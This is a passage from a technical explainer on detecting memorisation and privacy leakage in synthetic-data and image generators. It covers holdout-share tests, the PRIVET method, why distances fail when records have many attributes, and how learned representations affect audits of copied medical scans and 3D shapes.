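A holdout set supplies the baseline that the other rules lack. Platzer and Reutterer split the real records at random into equal training and holdout sets, and calculate

holdout share = (outputs closer to a training record + half of the ties) ÷ all outputs

If the model learned only general patterns, each output is equally likely to be closer to either set, so the share should be about 50 per cent. A single output's result is then no more informative than a coin toss, and only the share across outputs is informative.

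They tested seven generators on four tables, with 50,000 outputs for each. The outputs of six generators were almost equally distant from both sets. Those of the seventh, synthpop, which synthesises one variable at a time, were systematically too close to the training records. One of the seven generators came from Platzer's own company, but the method is simple enough for anyone to repeat. As a check, they made files by replacing between 10 and 90 per cent of the values in real records with values from other records. They could still detect these copies from the share, even at high levels of noise.

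The share is less sensitive to a few copies. If 1 per cent of outputs are exact copies and the rest are equally likely to be nearer to a training record or a holdout record, it rises only to 50.5 per cent. With 50,000 outputs, chance alone moves it by about 0.2 points, so the copies are barely detectable. If one output in 1,000 is a copy, the share is 50.05 per cent, and the effect of the 50 copies can't be distinguished from chance. The rule also ignores the size of the difference, so an exact copy of Anna counts the same as an output slightly nearer to her than to Emil. *TabKDE* (2026) calls the rule an imperfect measure of privacy because a holdout record may be nearly as close as the training record.

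### When the sets differ in size

Auditors seldom hold out half of their data, because they need it to train the model. With 8,000 training records and 2,000 holdout records, the nearest real record to one generated without copying is a training record 80 per cent of the time. An auditor who expects 50 per cent will wrongly conclude that the model is copying heavily.

The distances are also biased by the size of the set. Adding records fills the gaps, so the typical distance to the nearest record shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/k), where n is the number of records. With k = 5, making the set four times as large shortens this distance by about 24 per cent.

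In *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging*, Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson (2026) split brain measurements from the UK Biobank health study 80/20 into training and holdout sets. They divided each output's distance to the nearest training record by its distance to the nearest holdout record. A ratio below 1 would suggest memorisation, but the larger training set pushes the ratio below 1 for any model, so they first grouped people by age and sex and drew equal numbers of training and holdout records from each group.

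In the example above, this means setting aside 6,000 of the 8,000 training records. An output copied from one of those 6,000 will look ordinary because its original is no longer in the comparison. The auditor can repeat the measurement with different subsamples, or keep every record and rescale the distances.

### PRIVET, step by step

Even with equal sets, some records generated without memorisation will be very close to a training record. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) works through a similar case for membership inference, in which a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 is applied to 1,000 training records. If the model leaks nothing, the auditor should expect one hit. One or two would be unremarkable, but four or more would have only a 2 per cent chance of occurring, so the number of hits matters more than whether there are any.

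In *PRIVET*, Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to distances. They ask how many outputs would come this close if the model hadn't copied anyone. The method has five steps.

The distances from each training record to its nearest neighbour among the other training records show how close the records of different people in this population normally are.

**2. Fit a curve to the shortest distances.** Let F(u) be the chance that an honest output lies within distance u of some training record. The theory of extreme values predicts that the smallest of many distances will follow one of a few standard shapes. PRIVET fits two of them and keeps the better:

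- Weibull: F(u) = 1 − exp(−A · u^α)
- Gumbel: F(u) = 1 − exp(−A · e^(Bu))

In the Weibull curve, α corresponds to the intrinsic dimension. The Gumbel curve suits data with a very high one.

The curve lets the auditor estimate probabilities for distances shorter than any in the training file. With 2,000 training records, the shortest observed distance has a probability of about 1 in 2,000, so estimates for anything rarer depend on the fitted shape. Szatkownik and colleagues checked the curves against real records left out of the fit. The curves agreed well with these records over the fitted range, but for some datasets the agreement was worse at the smallest probabilities, where the method most depends on it. The largest deviations were for pictures of faces and human genomes.

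**3. Rank the outputs.** Find the distance from each of the M outputs to its nearest training record, and sort these distances. If the r-th smallest is u, the chance that an honest model would put at least r outputs within u is

P = 1 − Σ C(M, q) · F(u)^q · (1 − F(u))^(M − q), summed over q from 0 to r − 1

where C(M, q) is the number of ways to choose q outputs from M.

Suppose F(u) is 0.0001, so that one output in 10,000 comes this close without memorisation. A file of 10,000 outputs should then contain about one. If it contains exactly one, that output needs no further explanation, even though it looks like strong evidence of memorisation by itself. If it contains twelve, the excess is about eleven, and P is less than one in a billion.

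**4. Comparison with the holdout records.** PRIVET repeats the measurement against the holdout set. If the training and holdout sets differ in size, it first rescales the holdout distances. For a Weibull curve, it multiplies them by (training records ÷ holdout records)^(−1/α), which is 0.76 for an 80/20 split with α = 5.

Each output's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its training probability to its holdout probability. In crowded Harbour, an output that copies no one is close to records in both sets, so the two probabilities are similar. A copy of David is close to his record and far from every holdout record, so its score is very low.

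Before PRIVET scores an output, it also subtracts the excess it has already found among closer outputs from that output's rank. In the example, it treats the thirteenth-closest output as the second-closest, so the eleven suspected copies don't make every output after them look suspicious.

**5. Estimate the number of leaked outputs.** For each rank r, let u_train and u_hold be the r-th smallest distances to the training and holdout records. Then

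leaks(r) = the smaller of r and M · F(u_hold) − M · F(u_train)

The estimate for the file is the largest value over all ranks. If the model in the example is otherwise perfect, its twelfth-closest output to the holdout records lies at a distance where M · F is about 12. The estimate at that rank is 12 − 1 = 11, the same as before.

The holdout comparison matters more when the model is poor. Suppose the model's twelfth-closest output to the training records lies at a distance within which a perfect model would put 10 outputs. That excess of two is unremarkable on its own. But suppose the same count for the holdout records is 200. Then the model rarely produces outputs close to real people other than those it was trained on. The difference between 200 and 10 is 190, which the formula caps at 12, so all twelve outputs count as leaks.

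Taking the largest value over all ranks raises the estimate, because chance differences between the two sets will sometimes produce a positive count. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* similarly warns about choosing a threshold after seeing the results. In one set of image tests, though, Szatkownik and colleagues' estimate was zero when they had planted no copies.

### Copies from a poor model

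Szatkownik and colleagues tried the method on a diffusion model that they had trained for 1,000 passes through 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. They generated 1,000 pictures with it and used another network to turn each picture into a list of numbers before measuring distances.

Most of the outputs were farther from the training pictures than the training pictures were from each other. Many were blurry or had only the background colour and rough shape of a real photograph. But at the shortest distances, the outputs were much closer to the training pictures than to the holdout pictures. Szatkownik and colleagues compared these outputs with their nearest training pictures and saw memorised copies.

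A model can therefore copy some pictures before it has learned to generate the rest. The 2020 test missed copying on the half-moons data because the outputs were the same mix of copies and bad samples. Checking the close pairs by eye confirmed that they were copies, but didn't show how many copies lay outside the inspected region. The score for individual outputs also stops working for such a poor model, because both probabilities used in the score approach 1. The auditor then has only an estimate for the whole file and a list of the closest pairs to inspect.

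Szatkownik and colleagues say that authenticity cannot detect leaks from a model this poor. That seems too strong, since the authenticity rule flags an exact copy whatever the other outputs look like. It would not flag blurry outputs far from every training picture, so it may raise fewer false alarms here than with a good model.

### A probability under "no leakage"

A PRIVET probability of 0.0001 is the chance of such a short distance if the model has copied nobody. It does not mean that the output has a 99.99 per cent chance of being a copy, because that chance also depends on how often the model copies.

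Suppose that every copy falls within the distance in the example, and that an output that isn't a copy has a 0.0001 probability of doing so. If one output in 1,000 is a copy, a file of 10,000 contains about ten copies and one other output that is equally close by chance, so a close output has a 91 per cent chance of being a copy. If only one output in 100,000 is a copy, that chance drops to 9 per cent, even though the distance and its probability are the same. An auditor can estimate how often the model copies from the number of close outputs beyond those expected by chance. If there are twelve where one was expected, about eleven are probably copies, but the auditor can't tell from the count which ones.

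Even that figure is not a probability of identification, because PRIVET's calculation, unlike the match probability T/c, doesn't include an intruder, known facts or candidates. It also uses the training file, which an intruder normally doesn't have. If a model copies a photograph of a dog twelve times, PRIVET can return a tiny probability even though the copies identify nobody. The probability may be unremarkable when an output that the model didn't copy is close to David's record by chance, yet anyone who takes that output for David will learn roughly what he earns.

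## Why do radius counts fail when records have many attributes?

So far, Anna's record has contained only an age, a district and an income. A hospital record may have hundreds of attributes, and a genome has many thousands. With that many attributes, the ball around a person contains almost nobody until its radius reaches a certain size, and almost everybody once the radius is slightly larger, so hardly any radius gives a useful count. A close copy of a whole record is still easy to detect because it lies much nearer to the original than any other record does.

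### Small balls are empty

Suppose 10,000 records are spread evenly over d attributes, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If we ignore the edges, a box that extends r on either side of a person's record covers a fraction 2r of each attribute's range, and so (2r)ᵈ of the whole space. It should therefore contain 10,000 · (2r)ᵈ records. The table shows how large r must be for the box to contain 1, 10 or 1,000 records.

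| Attributes | Reach for 1 record | Reach for 10 records | Reach for 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.456 | 0.467 | 0.489 |

With two attributes, the ten people in the box differ from the target by at most 1.6 per cent of each range, so they are similar to her. With 100 attributes, the box covers 93 per cent of every range, and the ten people in it have little in common with her. A box narrow enough to contain only people like her is empty. Most people need an even wider box, because one that reaches 47 per cent of each range either side of them extends beyond the data. Averaged over people in all positions, the box must reach about 74 per cent either side to contain ten records.

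The last row also shows that, with 100 attributes, extending the box's reach by 7 per cent, from 0.456 to 0.489, raises the count from 1 to 1,000. With two attributes, the same rise requires a box 32 times as wide. So with 100 attributes, c is nearly always 0 or 1 at a small radius and counts nearly everyone at a large one.

A ball contains even fewer records. The largest ball that fits inside the cube has a radius of 0.5. It fills 79 per cent of the cube with two attributes and 0.25 per cent with ten. With 20 attributes, it would contain an average of 0.0002 records out of the 10,000.

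Database researchers had the same problem when they searched for similar records. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) describe trying to reproduce the results of a method that searched only within a set radius. Few, if any, of their searches returned an answer.

### Does synthesising more variables protect people?

Hornby and Hu found that the match risk fell as the agency synthesised more variables, even when they measured each file at the radius that gave the highest risk. Part of that drop may come from the matching rule, which requires both the synthetic income and the synthetic expenditure to be within range. An intruder could match on income alone, and if that works better, the lower figure understates the risk.

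Some of the fall in measured risk is probably real. If the model predicts income from expenditure, replacing Anna's true expenditure with a synthetic one weakens the link between her synthetic income and her true income. The agency can separate the two explanations by scoring the new file with the income range alone. If the risk returns to its earlier level, the matching rule caused the fall, but if it stays low, the extra synthesis has protected people.

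A fixed radius can be misleading, as a simple case shows. Suppose the agency moves every value by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, and the intruder knows the true values. The table gives the average match probability for 10,000 evenly spread people, again ignoring the edges.

| Attributes | Box reaching 0.05 | Box reaching 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
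| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A box that reaches 0.1 always contains the target's own record. Each extra attribute removes other people from the box, until the target is almost certainly the only person left. With the narrower box, the target's record has a one in two chance of falling within range on each attribute, or about one in 1,000 on all ten. An agency that used the narrower box would conclude that going from five attributes to ten had made the file 30 times safer, even though an intruder could now identify nearly everyone.

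Hornby and Hu advise searching for the worst radius, which would reveal the danger here because one of the boxes tried would reach 0.1. But if the model reproduces dozens of attributes with varying accuracy, a search that uses a single percentage for all of them could still miss the danger.

Research on older anonymisation methods is consistent with the right-hand column. Zakerzadeh, Aggarwal and Barker (2014) explain in *Towards Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality for High-Dimensional Privacy* that every extra attribute gives an attacker more to match on, even when the noise on each one is large. An agency therefore has to add much more noise to a wide table than to a narrow one.

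### Distances become nearly equal

An auditor might abandon the radius and use the distances themselves. These also change as attributes accumulate. Suppose each record has d independent attributes, and each attribute follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between two records on one attribute then has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up the d attributes gives

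squared distance: mean 2d, standard deviation √(8d)

The distance itself is therefore about √(2d). Its standard deviation is about √(8d) ÷ (2√(2d)) = 1, however many attributes there are. For a person at a typical distance from the centre of the data, the table also gives the distances to the nearest and farthest of 10,000 other records.

| Attributes | Distance between two records | Nearest of 10,000 | Farthest of 10,000 |
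|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 100 | 14 ± 1 | 11 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 141 ± 1 | 138 | 145 |

With two attributes, the farthest record is about 250 times as far away as the nearest, but with 10,000 attributes it is only 5 per cent farther away.

Beyer and colleagues proved that this happens under much weaker assumptions. Let D be the distance from a randomly chosen point to a random record, and keep the number of records fixed. If, for some power p, the variance of Dᵖ ÷ (mean of Dᵖ) shrinks to zero as attributes accumulate, then for any ε above zero

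Pr(farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) · nearest distance) → 1

In the bell-curve example with p = 2, that variance is 8d ÷ (2d)² = 2/d, which does shrink to zero.

The theorem does not specify how quickly the distances converge, so they simulated it with a million random points. With one attribute, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest. With 20 attributes, it was only four times as far. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives an example closer to the size of a survey file, with 10,000 random points in a cube with 50 attributes, each running from 0 to 1. The average distance between two points was 2.87, and the median distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour was 1.97.

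Collecting more records helps little. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that the contrast between near and far records grows with the size of the database, but very slowly when there are many attributes.

### Records that are near everyone

When distances are nearly equal, it matters less which record is nearest. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) notes that a little noise is then likely to change which record that is. An auditor who names Anna as the source of an output only because her record is the nearest may therefore be wrong.

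Some records also become the nearest neighbours of far too many others. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) generated 10,000 random points and counted how often each one was among another point's five nearest neighbours. The average count is always five, and with three attributes most points were fairly close to it. With 100 attributes drawn from a bell curve, a few points, which they call *hubs*, were among the five nearest neighbours of several hundred others.

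Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. In the bell-curve example with 100 attributes, a typical record is about 10 from the centre. A record 8.6 from the centre is, on average, about 1 closer to other records than a typical record is, which is a large difference when distances vary by only about 1. In a file of 10,000 records, the typical record has about one other record within a distance of 11, while the more central one has about 50.

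A training record near the centre of the data may be the nearest one to hundreds of outputs even if the model never copied it. Likewise, an output near the centre may be the nearest one to many training records. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* calls such points nuisance hubs, because they need not be meaningfully close to their neighbours.

In the bell-curve example, the count within a distance of 11 is also about 50 times higher for the central record. Radovanović and colleagues' claim that hubs do not occur when neighbours are all the points within a fixed distance therefore seems too general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition corrects for the central record's higher count by comparing it with the population, because new people from the population will also fall in that record's ball more often.

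### Which copies still stand out

Suppose a model reproduces a training record with 10,000 attributes and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. The copy is about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10 away from the original, while the nearest of 10,000 unrelated records is about 138 away. Even if the noise had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the natural variation between people, the copy would be only about 100 away.

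With two attributes, noise of 0.1 puts the copy about 0.14 from the original. Around a record at the centre of the data, roughly 100 of 10,000 unrelated records are at least that close. The extra attributes therefore make this kind of copying easier to detect, even though they make the count useless for describing how many people resemble the target.

Beyer and colleagues make the same exception to their result, saying that a search for the nearest record remains meaningful if one record matches exactly or almost exactly. They add that a near match is less likely to stay within the same small distance as the number of attributes grows, because each attribute adds to the total distance. With noise of 0.1, the copy is about 1 away with 100 attributes and 10 away with 10,000. An auditor who used a radius of 2 for both files would find the first copy and miss the second.

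Partial copies are harder to detect. If a model copies a share f of the attributes exactly and draws the rest independently, the distance to the original is about √(2d(1 − f)).

| Share of attributes copied | Distance with 100 attributes | Distance with 10,000 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.0 | 140 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 134 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 100 |
| None (nearest of 10,000 unrelated records) | 11 | 138 |

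With 10,000 attributes, a radius count can detect an output that copies 10 per cent of a record, but not one that copies 2 per cent, because other outputs are just as close by chance. That 2 per cent is 200 attributes, which could include Anna's diagnosis and everything needed to recognise her.

An auditor could address this by measuring distance within groups of attributes, an idea borrowed from Zakerzadeh and colleagues, who split wide tables into groups to anonymise each one separately. If the auditor divides the 10,000 attributes into 50 blocks of 200 and the model has copied one whole block, the distance within that block is 0, while the nearest unrelated record would be about 17 away. This works only if the copied attributes fall in the same block, and it requires 50 times as many comparisons, each of which could produce a false alarm.

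*The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that we can't judge whether distances are informative by whether they are nearly equal. It separates the true structure of the data from the noise, and concludes that neighbours can reflect that structure even when noise makes up most of the distance between them. An audit then has to test whether copies are closer than chance neighbours, which they may be even when all the other distances are almost the same.

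### Attributes and directions

Recording someone's height in both centimetres and inches adds an attribute but does not raise the intrinsic dimension. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many real datasets have a low intrinsic dimension, so distances between their records converge much less.

Two simulations by Beyer and colleagues show that correlation between attributes helps keep distances from converging only if the extra attributes add little new variation. In one, they computed all the attributes from the same two random numbers. Even with 100 attributes, distances behaved as they would with one or two. In the other, every attribute was correlated with all the others but also added some variation of its own, and distances converged almost as fast as they did with independent attributes.

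Radovanović and colleagues found a similar pattern in 50 real datasets. They measured the skewness of the neighbour counts, which rises when a few points are neighbours of very many others. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of recorded attributes and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension.

They also shuffled the values within each attribute, which preserves each attribute's distribution but breaks the links between attributes. One table had 216 attributes but an intrinsic dimension of about 8, and shuffling it raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5. Some datasets had a much larger gap between the number of attributes and the intrinsic dimension. For example, a medical dataset of 253 records had 15,154 attributes and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 10.

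An intrinsic dimension of 8 is far better for counting than 216, but it is still high. If records varied evenly in eight directions, a box would have to extend about 0.21 either side of a person, or 42 per cent of each range, to contain ten of 10,000 records.

### What an error in k does

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' detector depends directly on the intrinsic dimension k, because it scales a larger ball's share of the population down by (r/R)ᵏ to estimate a smaller one's. In the earlier worked example, the ratio of the model's share to the population's is

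0.00012 ÷ (0.001 × 0.3ᵏ)

| Assumed k | Ratio | Flagged at λ = 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | no |
| 4 | 15 | no |
| 5 | 49 | yes |
| 6 | 165 | yes |
| 20 | 3.4 billion | yes |

Every row uses the same outputs and training records. If the true value is 5, an auditor who estimates 4 will miss the copying, while one who estimates 20 would flag the ball even if it contained a single output.

Errors of this size are easy to make. The auditor estimates k from how much the radius must grow to hold twice as many records. The increase is 41 per cent if k is 2 and 26 per cent if k is 3, so these values are easy to tell apart, but it is 3.5 per cent if k is 20 and 3.4 per cent if k is 21. An estimate from ten neighbours of one record is also typically wrong by about a third, so a true value of 5 could easily come out as 3 or 7.

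Averaging over many records reduces that error only if k is the same everywhere, as the detector assumes. In a real table, people without jobs have no employer, wage or working hours to record, so their records may vary in fewer directions than those of people with jobs.

The estimate can also be wrong because the nearest records are too far away. In the bell-curve example with 100 attributes, the true value of k is 100, but in a file of 10,000 records the nearest neighbours are about 11 away, and at that distance the count grows as if k were about 50. Szatkownik and colleagues include the Gumbel curve in PRIVET for a related reason. When the intrinsic dimension is very high, they expect the shortest distances to follow the tail of a bell curve rather than a power of the radius.

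An auditor can reduce the effect of a wrong k by making the two balls closer in size. If the smaller ball has 0.8 times the radius of the larger, an error of one in k changes the ratio by a factor of only 1.25, compared with 3.3 in the example. But this requires enough training records close to the target. Halving the radius that holds ten records requires 2ᵏ times as many training records, which is 32 times as many when k is 5 and about a million times when k is 20.

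### How many real records a detector needs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved a limit on what any detector of this kind can achieve, which depends on how smooth the population is. Let p_ε be the largest share of the population that a ball can hold, wherever it lies, while the scaling rule stays accurate to within a tolerance that depends on ε. When the population has fine detail, p_ε is small and the rule works only for tiny balls.

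The theorem sets ε to 1/3 and requires the detector to succeed at least two thirds of the time. For any whole number κ, there is then a population with p_ε between 1/(9κ) and 1/κ for which the detector needs at least κ training records. In other words,

training records needed ≥ a constant ÷ p_ε

If p_ε is one in a million, for example, some populations require at least 111,000 training records. Generating more outputs does not lower this minimum, because the outputs come from the model's distribution, not the population's.

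This lower bound does not contain the number of attributes, so it does not prove that wider tables need more data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give an upper bound, an amount of data that is always enough for their own detector, and it grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of attributes. The two bounds do not show whether the extra data are necessary. Their detector finds every region where copying occurs, but they think a cleverer method might estimate the share of copied outputs without doing so.

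Dimension may still matter through p_ε. Suppose a population is smooth only over distances up to a tenth of its width. A ball that size holds very roughly 0.1ᵏ of the population, which is one in 100 when k is 2 and one in ten billion when k is 10. If the lower bound applied to such a population, it would require around a billion training records when k is 10.

The theorem also concerns the worst populations and the overall rate of copying. It does not prevent an auditor from recognising an output that matches Anna's record on all 10,000 attributes.

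Their detector also needs a great many outputs. The number of outputs its guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of training records, and for 10,000 records that square is 100 million.

### Copied sites in human genomes

Szatkownik and colleagues tested PRIVET on 5,004 genetic sequences from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of DNA from around the world. Each person contributes two sequences, one inherited from each parent. A sequence covers 65,535 sites on chromosome 1, far more attributes than any survey has. Each site is a 0 if the sequence matches a standard reference genome there and a 1 if it differs. The distance between two sequences is the number of sites at which they differ.

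They divided the sequences at random into three sets of 1,668. The first served as training records and the second as holdout records. The third, also made up of real sequences, stood in for a generator's output. In the main test, they chose a tenth of these outputs and overwrote a random share of the sites in each with the values from a similar training sequence. This was sometimes the nearest one and sometimes a more distant one, up to the 200th nearest, so that the test would not favour methods that look only at the nearest neighbour.

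When at least 20 per cent of the sites were copied, PRIVET could find about as many of the altered outputs as the authenticity rule did, with fewer false alarms. The authenticity rule found most of the altered outputs, but one would expect it to raise more false alarms because it flags at least half of a perfect model's outputs.

In another version, they also varied the share of altered outputs. PRIVET flagged an output if its training probability was less than a thousandth of its holdout probability. Once the share of copied sites reached 15 per cent, it found more of the altered outputs than authenticity did. When the two shares were too low in combination, it detected little or nothing.

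They repeated the test with only 198 sequences of 33,602 sites, 66 in each set. PRIVET began to detect copying at 18 per cent of sites when they altered a single output, and at 4.7 per cent when they altered 40 per cent of the outputs. The 2020 test by Meehan and colleagues could not run on so few sequences. The authenticity rule again found most of the altered outputs, but it raised many false alarms, and their number hardly changed with the share of sites copied.

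These thresholds are higher than the bell-curve calculation suggests. If the 65,535 attributes were independent, copying about 2 per cent of them should be enough to make an output closer to its source than any chance neighbour. But people inherit neighbouring sites together, so the sequences probably vary in far fewer than 65,535 independent ways. A similar training sequence also already agrees with the output at many of the sites that Szatkownik and colleagues overwrote, so copying those sites does not change the output.

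A real generator would probably be harder to audit than this test implies. The unaltered outputs were real human sequences, so they were exactly as close to the training records as new people would be. A generator that makes mistakes at many sites would produce outputs that are farther from everyone, including the people it had partly copied.

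## Can a better representation repair the distance?

Szatkownik and colleagues could compare genomes site by site because each site means the same thing in every sequence. Positions in a picture or text have no such fixed meaning. If a model copies a portrait but shifts it slightly to the left, the pixel that showed an eye may now show a cheek. The two pictures can then be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, although anyone would recognise the same person. Auditors therefore often pass pictures and texts through a neural network and compare the lists of numbers it produces. This catches many altered copies, but which ones depends on the network.

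### Why pixels and words mislead

By raw distance, a plain grey picture can be closer to a checkerboard than a copy of the checkerboard shifted by one pixel. In a 32 × 32 pixel checkerboard with one-pixel squares, where black is 0 and white is 1, the shift changes all 1,024 values, so the copy is √1,024 = 32 away from the original. The grey picture differs by only 0.5 at each pixel, so it is 16 away.

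Photographs are smoother than checkerboards, so a small shift changes the distance less, but it can still hide a copy. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* describes a test on 8,780 pairs of brain scans, one real and one generated in each pair. Three experts labelled the pairs as exact copies, near-copies or unrelated. The table shows the share of exact copies that each measure found when it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other pairs. For the last column, the researchers flipped the scans, rotated them slightly or changed their contrast.

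| Measure | Scans aligned | Scans altered |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 90.6% | 10.1% |
| SSIM, a standard formula for structural similarity | 100% | 11.7% |
| SSCD, a network that detects copied photographs | 54.0% | 27.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, a general biomedical network | 24.9% | 65.9% |
| DeepSSIM++, a network trained for this task | 94.3% | 91.2% |

The alterations left the anatomy intact but reduced the two pixel-based measures to little better than the 5 per cent that guessing would find. BioMedCLIP did better on the altered scans, but the researchers doubt that this reflects robustness.

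Partial copies are also hard to detect in texts, because a person's details may take up only one sentence. Suppose a 500-word hospital letter gives Anna's name and diagnosis in 20 words. A generated letter that repeats those 20 words among 480 new ones is far from the original by any measure that compares whole letters. A letter that repeats the other 480 words and leaves out those 20 is very close to the original, but it reveals nothing about her.

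### What a learned representation changes

A *representation*, or embedding, is the list of numbers φ(x) that a network computes from an item x. The auditor then uses

d(x, y) = distance between φ(x) and φ(y)

Balls, nearest neighbours and intrinsic dimension are now all defined in terms of these lists. Two items are near each other if the network gives them similar lists, even if a person would not think them alike.

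The network's training determines which differences it ignores. DeepSSIM++'s developers aligned pairs of scans and computed their SSIM. They then flipped, rotated and otherwise altered the scans, and trained the network to predict the original SSIM values from the altered versions. Its distances therefore reflect anatomy and change little with position or contrast. BioMedCLIP is meant for broader tasks, such as recognising what a medical image shows, for which the differences between two patients' brains matter much less.

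DeepSSIM++ may do less well on other data. Its training and test pairs were different but came from the same pool of scans, so the network had probably already seen many of the test images. Its developers acknowledge that they set its thresholds on this dataset. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is also high for a full audit. The study's 2,195 training scans and 65,850 generated ones form about 145 million pairs, so that rate would produce over seven million false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers chose half of the test pairs for their similarity.

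Some representations keep the faults of pixel distances. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) compressed medical images before measuring distances. They chose Isomap because it best preserved the order of the distances between the original images. That is sensible for estimating densities, but a method that preserves pixel distances will also keep a shifted copy far from its source.

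A holdout set protects the auditor from some of these faults. A poor representation distorts the distances to both training and holdout records, so it can hide copying but has no obvious way to create a difference between the two sets. For example, *CRAFT* (2026), a method for adapting generators to medical images, rewards a generator for outputs that resemble real images in a particular representation, so the outputs are expected to be close to the training images. They were about equally close to unseen test images, which suggests that the generator had learned what such images generally look like.

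This protection can fail if the network was also trained on the generator's training records. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* describes a method by Dar and colleagues that trains its network on the same scans as the generator. Such a network might represent those scans differently from holdout scans, even if the generator copied nothing.

### The copycat test

Szatkownik and colleagues tested PRIVET on disguised copies. They started with 10,000 pictures from a strong diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced a growing share of them with real training pictures. They distorted both kinds of picture in one of four ways:

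- posterising, which reduces the number of shades of each colour
- cropping to the central 28 × 28 pixels and padding the edges
- JPEG compression
- elastic warping

They then compared the distorted file with the undistorted training and test pictures, using DINOv2, a general-purpose network that turns each picture into 768 numbers.

When the file contained no copies, PRIVET estimated zero for every distortion. As copies were added, its estimates followed the true share closely for two of the four distortions and less accurately for the other two. The authenticity rule did worse on all four. It gave false alarms when there were no copies and missed many of the real ones as their number grew. In a smaller test, PRIVET also detected black-and-white copies, which a pixel-based measure could easily miss.

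Replacing DINOv2 with wavelet features, which a fixed formula computes from a picture's patterns at several scales, changed the results. These features describe each picture with 23,232 numbers, although it has only 3,072 pixel values. The pictures and copies stayed the same, so only the representation could explain the change.

DINOv2 also missed copies that a person would see at once. Some pictures generated by the diffusion model looked nearly identical to a training picture, but their DINOv2 distance from it was almost twice that of its duplicate in the training set. One pair of plainly different pictures was about as far apart as these near-copies were from the training picture. Szatkownik and colleagues conclude that a bad score is evidence of leakage under the chosen distance, but that a good score does not guarantee privacy.

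### Choosing a measure for 3D shapes

An auditor can test a distance measure before using it to audit a model. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested seven measures on 133 generated chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables from models they had already seen copy heavily. They used each measure to find the training shape nearest to each generated shape, then judged by eye whether the two were nearly identical.

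The most accurate measure was Light Field Distance, a 2003 method that compares an object's silhouettes from ten viewpoints. DINOv2 and SSCD performed poorly, even with pictures of each object from 12 angles. The test left out shapes for which no measure found a match, so it could not detect copies that all seven measures missed.

Pu and colleagues then trained one model on 50,000 3D shapes and another on a picture of each shape. They scored both with the rank test that Meehan and colleagues had used in 2020. For m outputs and n holdout items, let U be the number of pairs in which the output is farther from the training data than the holdout item is. The score is

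Z = (U − mn/2) ÷ √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

A negative score suggests copying. Since m and n were both 2,500, we can convert each score into the share of pairs in which the output was the closer of the two.

| Measure | 3D model: Z | Output closer | Picture model: Z | Output closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.70 | 37% | 8.58 | 43% |
| SSCD | 2.49 | 48% | −8.71 | 57% |
| Light Field Distance | −5.60 | 55% | not applicable | |

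An auditor using DINOv2 would find no sign of copying in either model. An auditor using the measure that had worked best for 3D shapes would report copying by the 3D model, and one using SSCD would report copying by the picture model.

But the negative scores may overstate the copying. Pu and colleagues prompted the models with captions from the training data, and they acknowledge that this can lower the score even for a model that generalises well. An auditor could avoid this by using captions from holdout items.

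### Copies of patients

The best-known evidence that image models copy individual records is from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues extracted over a thousand training images from diffusion models, including photographs of individual people and company logos. They also found these models much less private than generative adversarial networks, as *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) reports.

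In medical imaging, the copied record is often a patient's scan. The same paper reports that Dar and colleagues detected memorisation of about 37 per cent of patient scans across CT, MRI and X-ray models, and warned that a copy could be traced back to the patient. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* reports that nearly 70 per cent of the generated scans in that work were copies of patients' scans, and that radiologists' assessments supported the finding. Other kinds of generator also copied patients' scans, but their poorer image quality made the copies harder to recognise.

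The 70 per cent describes the model's output, while the 37 per cent describes the people at risk and can only rise as the model generates more scans. Both figures also depend on the measure used. When the brain-scan researchers retrained Dar and colleagues' network on their own data, the network found only 23 per cent of the exact copies at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, even with the scans aligned.

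Patients with unusual features may be most exposed. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* found that synthetic tumours resembled training examples more than the healthy anatomy did, and suggests this is because a tumour's shape and location are more distinctive. The paper judges that its model had not memorised the training data, but describes the criteria for memorisation as subjective across the field. For skin images, *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* describes the risk of memorisation as unmeasured, so it cannot be ruled out.

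### Faces that resemble strangers

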